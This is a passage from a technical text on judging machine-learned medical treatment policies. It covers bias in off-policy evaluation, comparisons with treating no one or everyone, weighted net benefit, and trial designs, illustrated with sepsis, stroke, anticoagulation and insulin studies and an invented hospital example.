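Gottesman and colleagues then compared the learned policy with the clinicians, a random policy and a policy of never treating. By one normalised estimator, never treating appeared to be the best. Its score came only from patients who had received neither fluid nor vasopressors, and they were at lower risk from the start. The outcome model overestimated the learned policy's value at about 70, although a value of about 50 would already mean that nobody died during stays of average length.

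In *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021) warned that statistical off-policy evaluation can give a very high score to an obviously bad policy that never treats critically ill patients. Most of the negative rewards in sepsis records come from patients who died, and clinicians had treated nearly all of these patients while they were critical. When a policy never treats critical patients, the evaluation gives these records weights close to zero, so most of the deaths drop out of the score. Nanayakkara and colleagues chose not to use this kind of evaluation and judged their policy by clinical knowledge and a model of the circulation.

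The one exception they mention, withdrawal of care after a family's decision, makes the estimate harder to interpret. If the invented hospital's four untreated patients were all receiving comfort care and all died, the estimate of mortality without treatment, using the full weights, would be 26%. If clinicians had instead withheld treatment because the four looked likely to recover, and each had a 10% risk of death, the expected estimate would be 8%. Without a record of why the four went untreated, a developer can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

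### An apparent gain in stroke care

Illness severity can distort an evaluation even when the records describe it in detail. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied this in a Korean registry of 129,033 stroke admissions to 20 hospitals. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted after guidelines changed in 2018. In the acute phase and again at discharge, the policy chose among six drug combinations, including no drug, to prevent further strokes. Rhee works for a company that develops medical AI.

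The main outcome was the modified Rankin scale at three months, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. Rhee trained policies with several methods and outcome definitions, and evaluated most of them with fitted Q evaluation. This version of the outcome model for repeated decisions predicts the outcome that follows each decision if the policy makes all the later ones.

The learned policy appeared slightly better than the clinicians under a standard definition of the outcome. Adding a penalty for early neurological deterioration increased the gain and made the statistical evidence seem strong. Rhee then predicted each patient's three-month score from 743 facts about their condition before treatment, and used the difference between the actual and predicted scores as the outcome. Rhee adjusted the deterioration penalty in a similar way.

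| Outcome used in training and evaluation | Estimated gain over clinicians | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
| Standard, with deterioration penalty | 0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| Three-month score corrected for severity | 0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 |
| Score and penalty both corrected | 0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |

On this measure, one point on the Rankin scale equals 0.167. The largest gain in the table is therefore about 6% of a point. The fully corrected gain is 1.5% of a point and is compatible with zero. In a smaller group of 35,744 patients with one-year outcomes, correction reduced an apparent gain of 0.0133 to −0.0004.

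Correcting only the three-month score, and not the deterioration penalty, lowered the estimate by 0.0167, more than the whole apparent gain. Correcting the penalty as well raised it back up by 0.0090, though that rise could be chance. After both corrections, three-quarters of the gain had disappeared. This figure is more useful than Rhee's 218.6%, which is the first change as a percentage of the net fall. A percentage above 100 can't be the share of the gain that severity explains.

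In a perfect evaluation, subtracting the predicted score would not change the difference between the two policies, because the score depends only on the patient's condition before treatment and the same amount is taken from both. The fall therefore suggests that fitted Q evaluation had not fully adjusted for severity, even though the records described it well enough to explain 70% of the variation in outcomes. Severity may not account for the entire fall, however, because each definition of the outcome produced its own policy, and the corrected definitions dropped an extra penalty for death. Rhee estimates that the correction may also have removed up to 27% of any real benefit, but allowing for that would raise 0.0033 only to 0.0045.

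In this registry, severity made the learned policy look better than it was. Confounding by indication could also make a policy that withholds treatment look better than it is when it is evaluated on other records.

### Evaluating only what the records support

One response is to evaluate a policy that stays closer to what clinicians did. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested a sepsis policy with and without such a restriction. They trained a language model to imitate clinicians' choices among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The policy draws eight suggestions from this model, and a separate model picks the one with the best predicted outcome, favoring suggestions on which its two sets of predictions roughly agree. With this design, the probability of every action can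 be calculated exactly, as importance weighting requires.

Without the restriction, the doubly robust estimate in 500 test patients from Boston was 0.881 for the policy and 0.667 for the clinicians. Survival counted as 1 and death as −1, with a small discount for later outcomes. The gain of 0.214 looks convincing, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.091 to 0.300.

The weights gave an effective sample size of 1.9 out of 500, meaning that 1.9 equally weighted patients would carry the same information. A single patient carried two-thirds of the total weight. The cap changed the ratio of the policy's probability to the clinicians' at 47% of the steps. The estimate of 0.881 is also implausibly good. For stays of this length, a value of about 0.92 would mean that everyone survived, so 0.881 implies mortality of roughly 2%, against 15% in the records.

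At a second hospital, in Beijing, Pei and colleagues evaluated a mixture of the new policy and usual care:

mixture = (1 − λ) · clinicians' probabilities + λ · new policy's probabilities.

They chose the largest λ between 0 and 1 that passed several tests on separate validation patients. At every step, the effective sample size had to be at least 10% of the number of patients, and no patient could normally carry more than 10% of the weight. They reduced λ further for any state where the mixture would make some action more than 20 times, or less than one-twentieth, as likely as it was under the clinicians.

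The estimated gain among the 571 patients there was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. A random policy mixed with usual care in the same way scored 0.330, the same as the clinicians. The mixture was most likely too close to usual care for the evaluation to detect a bad policy. The other explanation, that random vasopressor doses are as good as clinicians' decisions, is far less likely. The restriction made the estimates steadier, but they describe a partial move towards the new policy, and a small effect from such a move doesn't show that a complete switch would be safe.

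Clinicians in the invented hospital leave 2% of high-risk patients untreated. If no decision may become more than ten times as likely as it is under the clinicians, we can evaluate a policy that withholds the drug from 20% of these patients. The expected result is 56 deaths in the group instead of 50.6, which correctly indicates harm. But the evidence comes from only four untreated patients, and if all four survived, withholding the drug more often would look beneficial. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the ratios doesn't guarantee enough data on each action.

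In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) mix a fixed 10% of the clinicians' probabilities into the policy they evaluate, so that a single disagreement doesn't reduce a patient's weight to zero. The evaluated version of a no-treatment policy would therefore still treat some patients, about one in ten in the hypothetical high-risk group.

### Checking the evaluation

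The standard formula for effective sample size is

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

The effective sample size equals the number of patients when all the weights are equal. In the invented hospital, it is 89 for the no-treatment policy, based on 554 untreated patients. Capping the weights at 10 raises it to 434, even though the cap ruins the estimate. For the high-risk group alone, it is four with or without the cap. Developers should therefore report the effective sample size for each level of severity, calculated before any capping.

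A low effective sample size can also point to a faulty model of the clinicians' choices. In the stroke registry, the effective sample size was 94 out of 44,894, and the largest weight was 980 trillion. Each patient had only two decisions, so a weight that large means the model gave the decisions clinicians actually made an average probability of about one in 30 million each.

Developers should repeat the estimate with different caps. In the invented example, treating no one looks better than treating the high-risk group when the cap is below about 24 and worse when it is above, so the conclusion depends on the cap. But an estimate that is stable across caps isn't necessarily sound. Removing the cap only changed Pei and colleagues' estimate for the Boston patients from 0.881 to 0.877, yet the estimate still depended on about two patients' worth of information.

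A check for hidden confounding estimates how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to reverse the result. Suppose a larger set of records puts mortality among high-risk patients at 40% without the drug and 25% with it. Withholding the drug would look harmless only if the treated patients' mortality would have been 25% or less without it. Their odds of dying without the drug would then be at most half those of the patients who actually went untreated. Clinicians can then judge whether their reasons for choosing whom to treat could produce a difference that large.

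Rhee used a related measure, the E-value, which is how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The apparent gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18, which suggests that only an unrecorded factor with extremely strong links to both could explain it. Yet most of the gain disappeared after correction for recorded severity, and Rhee notes that the E-value covers only unrecorded factors. The value of 18 is also doubtful, because Rhee derived it from the ratio of the gain to its standard error, and that ratio would rise with more data even if the gain stayed the same.

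Comparing several estimators helps most when they can fail for different reasons. In the stroke data, a doubly robust estimate with capped weights differed from fitted Q evaluation by 0.055, eight times the apparent gain under the standard outcome. Both methods favoured the language-model policy in Boston, but the doubly robust estimate used the fitted Q predictions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Fitted Q evaluation also put the clinicians' value at 0.567, about 0.10 below the doubly robust figure, even though the clinicians' results are in the records. The policy's gain by fitted Q evaluation was 0.118, only slightly larger than that difference.

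Another test is to evaluate policies known to be bad. Zhiyao Luo and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that reinforcement learning for treatment decisions needed critical re-examination. In the later thesis *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (2025), Luo re-examined sepsis policies using several evaluation methods and reward definitions, and recommended comparing them with supervised learning and simple rules. For insulin dosing in intensive care, Luo used the scores of such naive policies to choose the evaluation method.

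The set of bad policies used in the test should include one that never treats, because that policy can benefit from the bias the test is meant to detect. A random policy is easier to catch because it gives high doses to stable patients and withholds them from patients in shock. Pei and colleagues included a random policy but not a no-treatment policy, so their comparison doesn't show whether their method would have overestimated the benefit of never treating.

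Testing an evaluation method with a deliberately bad policy only works where other evidence, such as a randomised trial, has already shown that treatment helps. A good score for withholding the drug would be a clear error in the invented high-risk group, but it might be correct in the low-risk group, where the drug may do more harm than good. The bad policy should therefore withhold treatment from the high-risk group and otherwise copy the learned policy. If it scores as well as the learned policy, the developer should stop using that evaluation method to compare the two.

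Plots of mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses, like the one for medDreamer, also need to be compared with plots for random and no-treatment policies. When Gottesman and colleagues made such plots, the learned policy and both of these baselines produced a U shape, and the three curves for vasopressors were indistinguishable.

### When the records cannot settle the question

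We can't tell from the invented records how the 196 treated high-risk patients would have done without the drug. Even if the estimates for the other two groups are exactly right, mortality under the no-treatment policy could be anywhere from about 6% to 26%. Treating the high-risk group gives 11.0%, which is within that range. Narrowing the range requires assuming that the four untreated high-risk patients resemble the other 196.

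If that assumption is reasonable, more records will help. A developer would need about 70 untreated high-risk patients for an 80% chance of distinguishing their 40% mortality from the 25% with the drug. With 2% going untreated, that requires records of about 3,500 high-risk patients. But if clinicians had unrecorded reasons for leaving those patients untreated, more records would make the estimate more precise without removing its bias. More records also don't help if the outcome leaves out deterioration during untreated periods, as one definition did in the prostate cancer simulation.

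A developer in this position can limit the policy to decisions where clinicians already differ. The hypothetical hospital could keep usual care for high-risk patients and let the policy advise on the middle group, where clinicians treated half of the patients. There would still be too few records to judge that advice. With 150 treated and 150 untreated patients, the expected difference in mortality is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7.5 points.

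## Comparing the policy with treating no one, everyone or the same number at random

A policy's estimated value is hard to interpret without a comparison. If 89% of patients would survive under a policy, a reader still needs to know how many would survive if the hospital treated nobody or everybody. In the formulas below, V(none) is the value of treating nobody, V(all) is the value of treating everybody, and p is the proportion of patients the policy treats.

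| Compared with | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Treating no one | V(π) − V(none) | Does the policy do any good? |
| The better uniform strategy | V(π) − max{ V(all), V(none) } | Do individual decisions add anything? |
| Treating the same number at random | V(π) − [ p · V(all) + (1 − p) · V(none) ] | Does the policy pick the right patients? |

Here are the results for the invented population of 1,000, in deaths prevented. A negative figure means the policy prevents fewer deaths than the comparison.

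| Policy | Against no one | Against the better uniform strategy | Against the same number at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | −47.5 | 0 |
| Treat 200 low-risk patients | 1 | −46.5 | −8.5 |
| Treat the high-risk group | 30 | −17.5 | 20.5 |
| Treat the high- and middle-risk groups | 45 | −2.5 | 21.25 |
| Treat everyone | 47.5 | 0 | 0 |

### Gain over the better uniform strategy

Xi and colleagues judge whether a learned policy is worth having by its gain over the better of two uniform strategies, treating everyone or treating no one. In their simulated trials, the gain was essentially zero when the treatment had the same effect on everyone's odds, 0.017 when the effect varied weakly and 0.056 when it varied strongly. A gain of 0.056 means 56 more good outcomes per 1,000 patients. In the HIV trial ACTG 175, treating nearly everyone had the highest estimated value, so selecting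 patients added nothing.

The area under the uplift curve adds up the estimated benefit as treatment extends from the highest-ranked patients to everyone. It averaged 85.0 when the treatment's effect on the odds was the same for everyone and 86.1 when that effect varied strongly. The area mostly reflects how well the treatment works overall, so it can't show whether a policy selects patients well.

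In the invented population, every selective policy does worse than treating everyone, because the table includes only deaths and the drug prevents some deaths in every group. The comparison becomes informative once the table also includes bleeds.

### Random treatment at the same rate

Imai and Li (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*, call the gain over treating the same number of patients at random the population average prescriptive effect. In an invented example, treating 200 patients at random would prevent 0.2 × 47.5 = 9.5 deaths. Treating the 200 at high risk would prevent 30, so selecting patients by risk accounts for 20.5 of the 30 deaths prevented.

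A policy can have a high value even if it selects patients poorly. For example, a policy that treated everyone except 200 middle-risk patients would prevent 37.5 deaths, more than the 30 prevented by treating only the high-risk group. But treating the same number of patients, 800, at random would prevent 38.

The prescriptive effect is zero for both treating no one and treating everyone, because neither policy involves any selection. *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (2024) points out that a policy has the most room to differ from random treatment when it treats about half the population. A low score can therefore mean either poor selection or a treatment rate near 0% or 100%. Imai and Li recommend comparing two policies at the same maximum treatment rate.

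To summarise performance over all treatment rates, they rank patients by priority and plot the average outcome as the maximum rate rises from 0% to 100%. A straight line shows the outcome of random treatment. The area between the curve and the line is

∫₀^q V(top p) dp + (1 − q) · V(top q) − ½ [ V(all) + V(none) ],

where V(top p) is the value of treating the highest-ranked share p, and q is the share at which the policy stops even if it may treat more.

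The area is the average advantage over random treatment across all maximum rates. It is 13.6 deaths per 1,000 if the hospital ranks the invented patients by risk group and never stops early, 3.25 if it stops after the high-risk group, and −23.75 if it treats no one. Unlike the prescriptive effect at the policy's own rate, the area penalises withholding treatment.

It also averages over treatment rates that the hospital can't use, because a limit of 20 bleeds allows at most 40% of patients to have the drug. Imai and Li note that developers can restrict the area to a chosen range. For rates up to 40%, the average advantage is 15.5 deaths per 1,000.

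None of these comparisons includes usual care. If the invented hospital's doctors already treat exactly the high-risk group, a policy that does the same results in 20.5 fewer deaths than random treatment but doesn't change who gets treated.

### Net benefit

Net benefit puts benefit and harm on one scale. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it in 2006, in a method called decision curve analysis, to judge models that predict who has a disease. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula:

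net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w.

The first product is the share of all patients who have the disease and are treated. The second, before it is multiplied by the weight w, is the share who are treated but don't have the disease. The weight is the odds at the threshold probability, the lowest probability of disease at which treatment would be worthwhile. At a threshold of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, so nine unnecessary treatments cancel out the benefit of one correct treatment.

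This formula counts treating a patient who has the disease as correct, whether or not the treatment helps. If "disease" meant dying without the drug, treating the invented high-risk group would count as 80 correct treatments, although the drug prevents only 30 deaths.

Vickers, Kattan and Sargent (2007), in *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials*, therefore extended it to treatment effects:

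net benefit = reduction in event rate − treatment rate × T.

T is the smallest reduction in risk for which a patient would accept treatment. A patient who wants a reduction of at least 5 percentage points implicitly judges the event to be 20 times as bad as the treatment.

If a bleed counts as half a death, T in the invented population is half the 5% risk of bleeding, or 2.5 percentage points. The score per 1,000 patients is then the number of deaths prevented minus half the number of bleeds. The last column repeats the calculation with a bleed counted as a fifth of a death.

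| Policy | Deaths prevented | Bleeds | Score, weight 0.5 | Score, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat 200 low-risk patients | 1 | 10 | −4 | −1 |
| Treat everyone | 47.5 | 50 | 22.5 | 37.5 |
| Treat the high-risk group | 30 | 10 | 25 | 28 |
| Best policy within the limit of 20 bleeds | 40 | 20 | 30 | 36 |
| Treat the high- and middle-risk groups | 45 | 25 | 32.5 | 40 |

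At a weight of 0.5, deciding patient by patient works better than treating everyone. The best policy scores 10 more than treating everyone, and the best policy within the limit scores 7.5 more. Obeying the limit therefore lowers the score by 2.5, the equivalent of 2.5 more deaths per 1,000 patients.

At a weight of 0.2, that loss rises to 4, and treating everyone now scores higher than the best policy within the limit. A hospital that gave bleeding this weight would therefore do better to give everyone the drug.

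### Decision curves

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, or equivalently the weight, with one line for each strategy. For the invented population, the highest line changes three times:

| Weight of a bleed, in deaths | Best strategy | Price of the 20-bleed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Treat everyone | 4.5 to 7.5 |
| 0.1 to 1 | Treat the high- and middle-risk groups | 4.5, falling to 0 |
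| 1 to 3 | Treat the high-risk group | 0 |
| Above 3 | Treat no one | 0 |

The lines are best compared at one weight at a time. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) warns against averaging over thresholds, because two scales that rank policies the same way at every threshold can rank their averages differently. For example, when scores are measured in deaths, averaging them at weights of 0.2 and 1 gives 24 for treating the high-risk group and 17.5 for treating everyone. When the same scores are measured in bleeds, the averages are 80 and 92.5, so the order reverses.

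Vickers and colleagues applied their method to chemotherapy after surgery for colorectal cancer. They used data from 3,302 patients in seven randomised trials and a model that predicts each patient's benefit. For each value of T, they kept the patients whose random allocation matched the model's recommendation and calculated the net benefit, shown here as recurrences or deaths prevented per 100 patients.

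| Smallest benefit the patient would accept | Treat everyone | Follow the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 5 points | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 10 points | −1.4 | 1.3 |
| 15 points | −6.4 | −0.6 |

For patients who would accept chemotherapy for a benefit of 2 points, following the model was worse than treating everyone, by the equivalent of one more recurrence or death per 143 patients, because the model withheld treatment from people who would have wanted it. This preference is not rare. In a survey of breast cancer patients that Vickers and colleagues cite, half would accept chemotherapy for a benefit of less than 5 points. For patients who would accept it only for a benefit of at least 15 points, treating no one, which scores zero, was better than following the model.

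These differences are less certain than they appear in the table. At a threshold of 5 points, the patients whom the model would leave untreated had an event rate of 24.6% without chemotherapy and about 22.1% with it. The difference is 2.6 points, with a margin of error of about 4.9. The reason for not treating these patients is that they would gain less than 5 points, but the trials don't establish this.

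### Anticoagulation in atrial fibrillation

Cardiologists have used a weighted score of this kind for years. Warfarin, a blood thinner, prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation but can cause bleeding in the brain. Singer, Chang and colleagues (2009), in *The net clinical benefit of warfarin anticoagulation in atrial fibrillation*, followed 13,559 patients and calculated

net clinical benefit = strokes and other clots prevented − 1.5 × brain haemorrhages caused,

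both as annual rates. The weight of 1.5 reflects the greater damage that a brain haemorrhage does.

| Patients | Net benefit per 100 a year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.68 | 0.34 to 0.87 |
| Highest stroke risk (CHADS₂ score of 4 to 6) | 2.22 | 0.58 to 3.75 |
| Aged 85 or older | 2.34 | 1.29 to 3.30 |
| Previous stroke | 2.48 | 0.75 to 4.22 |

Patients who scored 0 or 1 on CHADS₂, a six-point score for stroke risk, had essentially no net benefit. The result for the oldest patients matters because they also have a high risk of bleeding, so a policy that only limited bleeding might exclude them first. The data are observational, and Singer and colleagues acknowledge that some confounding may remain.

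Researchers disagree about the weight. *The optimal antithrombotic strategy for post-stroke patients with atrial fibrillation* (2024) compares the 1.5 with two other published weights, 2.44 and 3.08. One way to derive a weight is to compare deaths after each type of stroke. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial of aspirin with and without clopidogrel in which the hazard of death was three times as high after a haemorrhagic stroke as after an ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a clot.

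For most patients, the choice of weight changes little. Singer and colleagues found the same pattern with weights of 1 and 2. In *A net clinical benefit analysis of warfarin and aspirin on stroke*, warfarin prevented 0.70 ischaemic strokes per 100 patients a year and caused 0.07 brain haemorrhages. The net benefit was 0.63 when a haemorrhage counted the same as a stroke (a weight of 1) and 0.56 when it counted twice as much (a weight of 2). A haemorrhage would have to be about ten times as bad as a stroke to cancel the benefit.

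For people who have already survived a brain haemorrhage, whether treating everyone is better than treating no one depends on how heavily a haemorrhage is weighted relative to a stroke. Liu, writing for the clinicians' website JournalFeed, summarises evidence that newer anticoagulants prevented one ischaemic stroke for every 13 such patients treated and caused one brain haemorrhage for every 24, or about 77 strokes prevented and 42 haemorrhages caused per 1,000 patients.

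| Weight of a haemorrhage | Net strokes prevented per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35 |
| 1.5 | 14 |
| 2.44 | −25 |
| 3.08 | −51 |

The break-even weight is about 1.85 (24/13), between the published values. A second NEJM Clinician summary, of four trials with 650 participants, reports that anticoagulation reduced ischaemic stroke more than it increased bleeding in the brain. This result justifies recommending treatment only if the two events are about equally bad.

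A result can hold at every weight and still be unreliable. In the 2024 comparison of weights, the newer anticoagulants had a net benefit over antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin at all three weights, of 3.65 to 3.84 per 100 patients a year, while warfarin had a net harm of 2.13 to 2.46. But in an earlier randomised trial, warfarin was clearly better than a pair of antiplatelet drugs at preventing clots. The patients in the 2024 cohort were different, since all had had a stroke and had narrowed arteries, but such a large gap between two kinds of anticoagulant may well reflect which patients received each one, and changing the weight can't reveal whether it does.

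### How quickly the treated share can change

Zhang, Luo and He (2026), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes*, studied outcomes that fall into ordered categories, such as poor, good and excellent health. Their policy treats people whose probability of a better outcome with treatment exceeds a utility threshold:

C = loss from treating someone who doesn't benefit / (that loss + gain from treating someone who does).

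No trial can measure the probability of individual benefit exactly, for the reasons given earlier for the counterfactual harm rate. When the policy can take any form, Zhang and colleagues use the midpoint of the range in which this probability could lie, which minimises the worst-case loss. In the invented high-risk group, the drug saves between 15% and 40% of patients, so the rule treats them if C is below the midpoint, 0.275.

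In simulations, the policy treated nearly everyone when C was close to zero and nearly no one when it was close to one. Zhang and colleagues then used survey data on 8,319 people to decide who should have a retirement account through their employer, with self-rated health as the outcome. The treated share fell from about 80% at a threshold of 0.25 to 50% at 0.30, and most of the change from treating nearly everyone to treating nearly no one came between 0.25 and 0.35. A retirement account isn't a medical treatment, and the data can't show that having one improves health.

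A threshold of 0.25 means weighting the loss at a third of the gain, and 0.35 means weighting it at just over half. Few people could say with confidence which of these matches their values. Zhang and colleagues recommend examining the policy's decisions over the whole plausible range of thresholds, especially where the share of patients treated changes quickly.

### Are the weights arbitrary?

Weighted scores are open to the fair objection that nobody knows how many bleeds equal a death, and a developer could choose the weight that favours the preferred policy. But a hard limit also implies a weight, even though nobody has to state it. Given its exchange rate, the limit of 20 bleeds makes medical sense only if a bleed is at least as bad as a death.

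The weight implied by a limit also depends on the patients. If 500 of the 1,000 patients were at high risk, a limit of 20 bleeds would leave 100 of them untreated, and allowing one more bleed would prevent three more deaths. If only 50 were at high risk and 100 at middle risk, the hospital could treat all of them and 250 low-risk patients as well, and allowing one more bleed would prevent only 0.1 more deaths. The same limit implies a weight of 3 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, whereas a stated weight would be the same in both.

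Other methods meant to avoid weighting outcomes also weight them implicitly. *Clinical risk predictors in atrial fibrillation patients following successful coronary stenting* reports a "net clinical benefit" that counts death from cardiovascular causes, stroke, major bleeding and several other events together. Because no weights are stated, a major bleed counts as much as a death.

*Optimal treatment regimes for the net benefit of a treatment* (2025) uses "net benefit" in another sense. It builds on a method that compares pairs of treated and untreated patients on the most important outcome first, and on the next outcome only if they tie. In the invented low-risk group, about 95% of pairs would tie on survival, and bleeding would decide those comparisons. If bleeds were equally common among treated patients who lived and who died, a bleed would count about 95% as much as a death in this group,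 and about 55% as much in the high-risk group, where 55% of pairs tie.

So the objection is a reason to show results at several weights, and to agree on the range of weights before seeing the results, but not to prefer a limit.

A hard limit is still justified in some situations. A hospital may have a fixed capacity to manage the harm. If it can safely manage 20 serious bleeds a year, the twenty-first is much worse than the first. A law or a regulator may also set a ceiling that the hospital has no authority to relax. Finally, the estimate of harm may be much more reliable than the estimate of benefit, as when a trial measured bleeding well but recorded few deaths. A limit then restricts the damage if the benefit turns out not to be real. This argument is strongest when a policy is new, and weakens as evidence of benefit accumulates. In all these cases the developer can still tell whoever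 set the limit how much expected benefit is lost by keeping to it.

### Intervals and patient groups

Each comparison needs its own confidence interval, calculated from the same patients under both strategies, because separate intervals for the two values don't show how precise the estimated difference is. Suppose a trial gave the drug to a random half of 1,000 people from the invented population. The prescriptive effect of treating the high-risk group would be 20.5 deaths per 1,000 with a margin of error of about 21, so the interval would just include zero. With 4,000 people, the margin would be about 11.

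If a developer picks the best of many policies and then reports its gain on the same patients, the reported gain will usually be too large. Imai and Li provide confidence intervals for trials used both to train and to evaluate a policy, and these intervals account for the random splitting of the data. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) provides confidence intervals for decision curves and a correction for overfitting. Repeated tenfold cross-validation worked best for this correction in the paper's simulations. When Vickers, Kattan and Sargent fitted a new model to just one of the seven chemotherapy trials, the model's apparent benefit was generally larger than in the pooled data, and they considered it over-optimistic.

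A good overall score can also hide a loss in one group. At a weight of 0.5, treating everyone in the invented population scores 22.5. The high-risk group adds 25 and the middle group adds 7.5, but the low-risk group subtracts 10. A report should give the score, the treatment rate and the interval for each group at each weight.

Developers should also compare predicted with observed benefit among patients with similar predictions, which *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* (2023) calls calibration for benefit. If a policy withholds treatment because it predicts a gain of 1 point, and a trial shows that such patients gain 5, the policy is under-treating them. Estimates for small groups will have wide intervals, and an interval that includes zero isn't evidence that the group should go untreated. Xi and colleagues advise stating which groups have too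 little data and where new studies are needed.

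## Testing the policy with clinicians and patients

A policy's effect on patients depends on what clinicians do with its recommendations. They may ignore good advice, follow bad advice or act too late, and records of care given before the policy existed can't show which of these will happen. Zhao arranges the evidence for a policy as a six-rung ladder. The first four rungs come before any patient is involved: formulating the problem, checking what the data can show, estimating the policy's value and stress testing it. The last two are prospective evaluation (studying the policy in live use) and monitoring after launch.

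For prospective evaluation, Zhao recommends moving from silent running to limited decision support and then to a controlled trial, as far as the risks allow. A safe but inactive policy would look different at each stage:

| Stage | What happens | Sign of a safe but inactive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The policy makes live recommendations that no clinician sees | It recommends nothing for patients who need treatment, or recommends it hours late |
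| Supervised recommendations | Clinicians see each recommendation and decide | Clinicians keep adding treatment that the policy left out, or start treating less themselves |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients have care guided by the policy | Fewer adverse events but worse outcomes from the illness |
| Monitored use | The policy becomes part of routine care | The treatment rate falls among equally ill patients |

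Silent running can reveal practical causes of inactivity that don't show up in old records. An archive may list a blood result under the time the sample was taken, even though the result reached the ward an hour later. If the policy recommends "no change" whenever a result is missing, it will recommend treatment less often in live use than it did on the archived data. Silent running can't show whether the policy benefits patients, because they all receive the treatment their clinicians chose.

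When clinicians supervise a policy's recommendations, patients can do well even if the policy is inactive and contributes nothing, because clinicians who distrust it add the missing treatment themselves. If clinicians trust such a policy, some patients go untreated.

The ladder specifies kinds of evidence but sets no trial endpoints, margin for acceptable harm or minimum level of treatment. Zhao lists the distribution of actions among the things to monitor, which would reveal a fall in treatment, but does not say how large a fall should prompt a response.

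### Why a trial needs endpoints for both benefit and harm

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new approach is worse than the existing one by more than a stated margin. If the trial measures harm, the new approach passes when the upper confidence limit on the extra harm is below the margin.

Suppose doctors in the invented hospital already treat the high-risk group, so usual care leads to 10 serious bleeds and 110 deaths per 1,000 patients. A trial assigns 200 patients to usual care and 200 to the no-treatment policy, with a margin of 2 percentage points for bleeding. None of the 200 patients in the no-treatment group bleeds, so the upper limit on the extra risk is below 2 points whatever happens under usual care, and the no-treatment policy always passes.

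Expected mortality is 14% under the no-treatment policy and 11% under usual care, but a trial just large enough to test for bleeding has only about a 15% chance of detecting the difference. Such a trial could therefore lead to the approval of a policy that causes 30 more deaths per 1,000 patients than usual care. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 1,900 patients in each group.

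The remedy is to require superiority on benefit together with non-inferiority on harm:

lower confidence limit of (benefit with the policy − benefit with usual care) > 0

upper confidence limit of (harm with the policy − harm with usual care) < m,

where m is the margin. Both conditions must hold. If the treatment works, the no-treatment policy has less benefit than usual care and will almost always fail the first condition.

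Requiring superiority may be unreasonable where usual care is already excellent and the policy's main advantage is saving time. The trial can then test non-inferiority on benefit as well, but the margin should be smaller than the benefit of usual care over no treatment. In the invented hospital, usual care lowers mortality by 3 percentage points compared with treating no one. With a mortality margin of 4 points, a policy of treating no one would pass a large enough trial. A margin of 1 point would preserve at least two-thirds of the benefit of usual care.

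### Randomised trials of insulin dosing

Insulin is well suited to this kind of trial because one glucose sensor measures the effects of both too much and too little. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested a machine learning system that recommends the next day's insulin doses, though they don't describe it as reinforcement learning.

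The trial enrolled 149 adults with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes at three hospitals in Shanghai. It randomly assigned each patient to receive doses chosen by the system or by senior endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience. Physicians reviewed the system's recommendations on morning rounds. Patients wore a sensor for the five days of the trial, but nobody used its readings to choose doses.

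| Measure | System | Senior physicians | Estimated difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range, 70 to 180 mg/dL | 76.4% | 73.6% | 2.7 points (−2.7 to 8.0) |
| Time at 54 to 70 mg/dL | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2 points (−1.3 to 1.8) |
| Time above 250 mg/dL | 4.0% | 4.2% | −0.2 points (−2.8 to 2.4) |
| Median daily insulin | 27.2 units | 30.2 units | −5.4 units (−9.3 to −1.6) |

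The main endpoint was time in range, with a non-inferiority margin of 6 percentage points. The lower confidence limit for the difference between the groups was −2.7 points, so the system was non-inferior to the physicians, but the trial didn't show that it was better. Neither group had an episode of severe low glucose or ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid that can follow a lack of insulin. With 75 patients in the system's group, zero events is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

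The other results suggest that the system was not withholding treatment, despite the lower insulin dose. Patients in its group spent no more time above 250 mg/dL, and their average glucose before breakfast was lower, at 131 mg/dL compared with 142. The difference in insulin also disappeared when Ying and colleagues adjusted for the doses patients were taking at the start.

However, the trial had no group that stayed on its first-day doses. If leaving doses unchanged for five days would have lowered time in range by only 2 or 3 points, a system that never adjusted them could also have passed. The trial also set no margins for low glucose, so its low-glucose results are exploratory.

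This appears to be the newest randomised trial of a learned policy for hospital insulin doses. In *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) searched for trials up to July 2026 and found seven, all published between 2020 and 2025.

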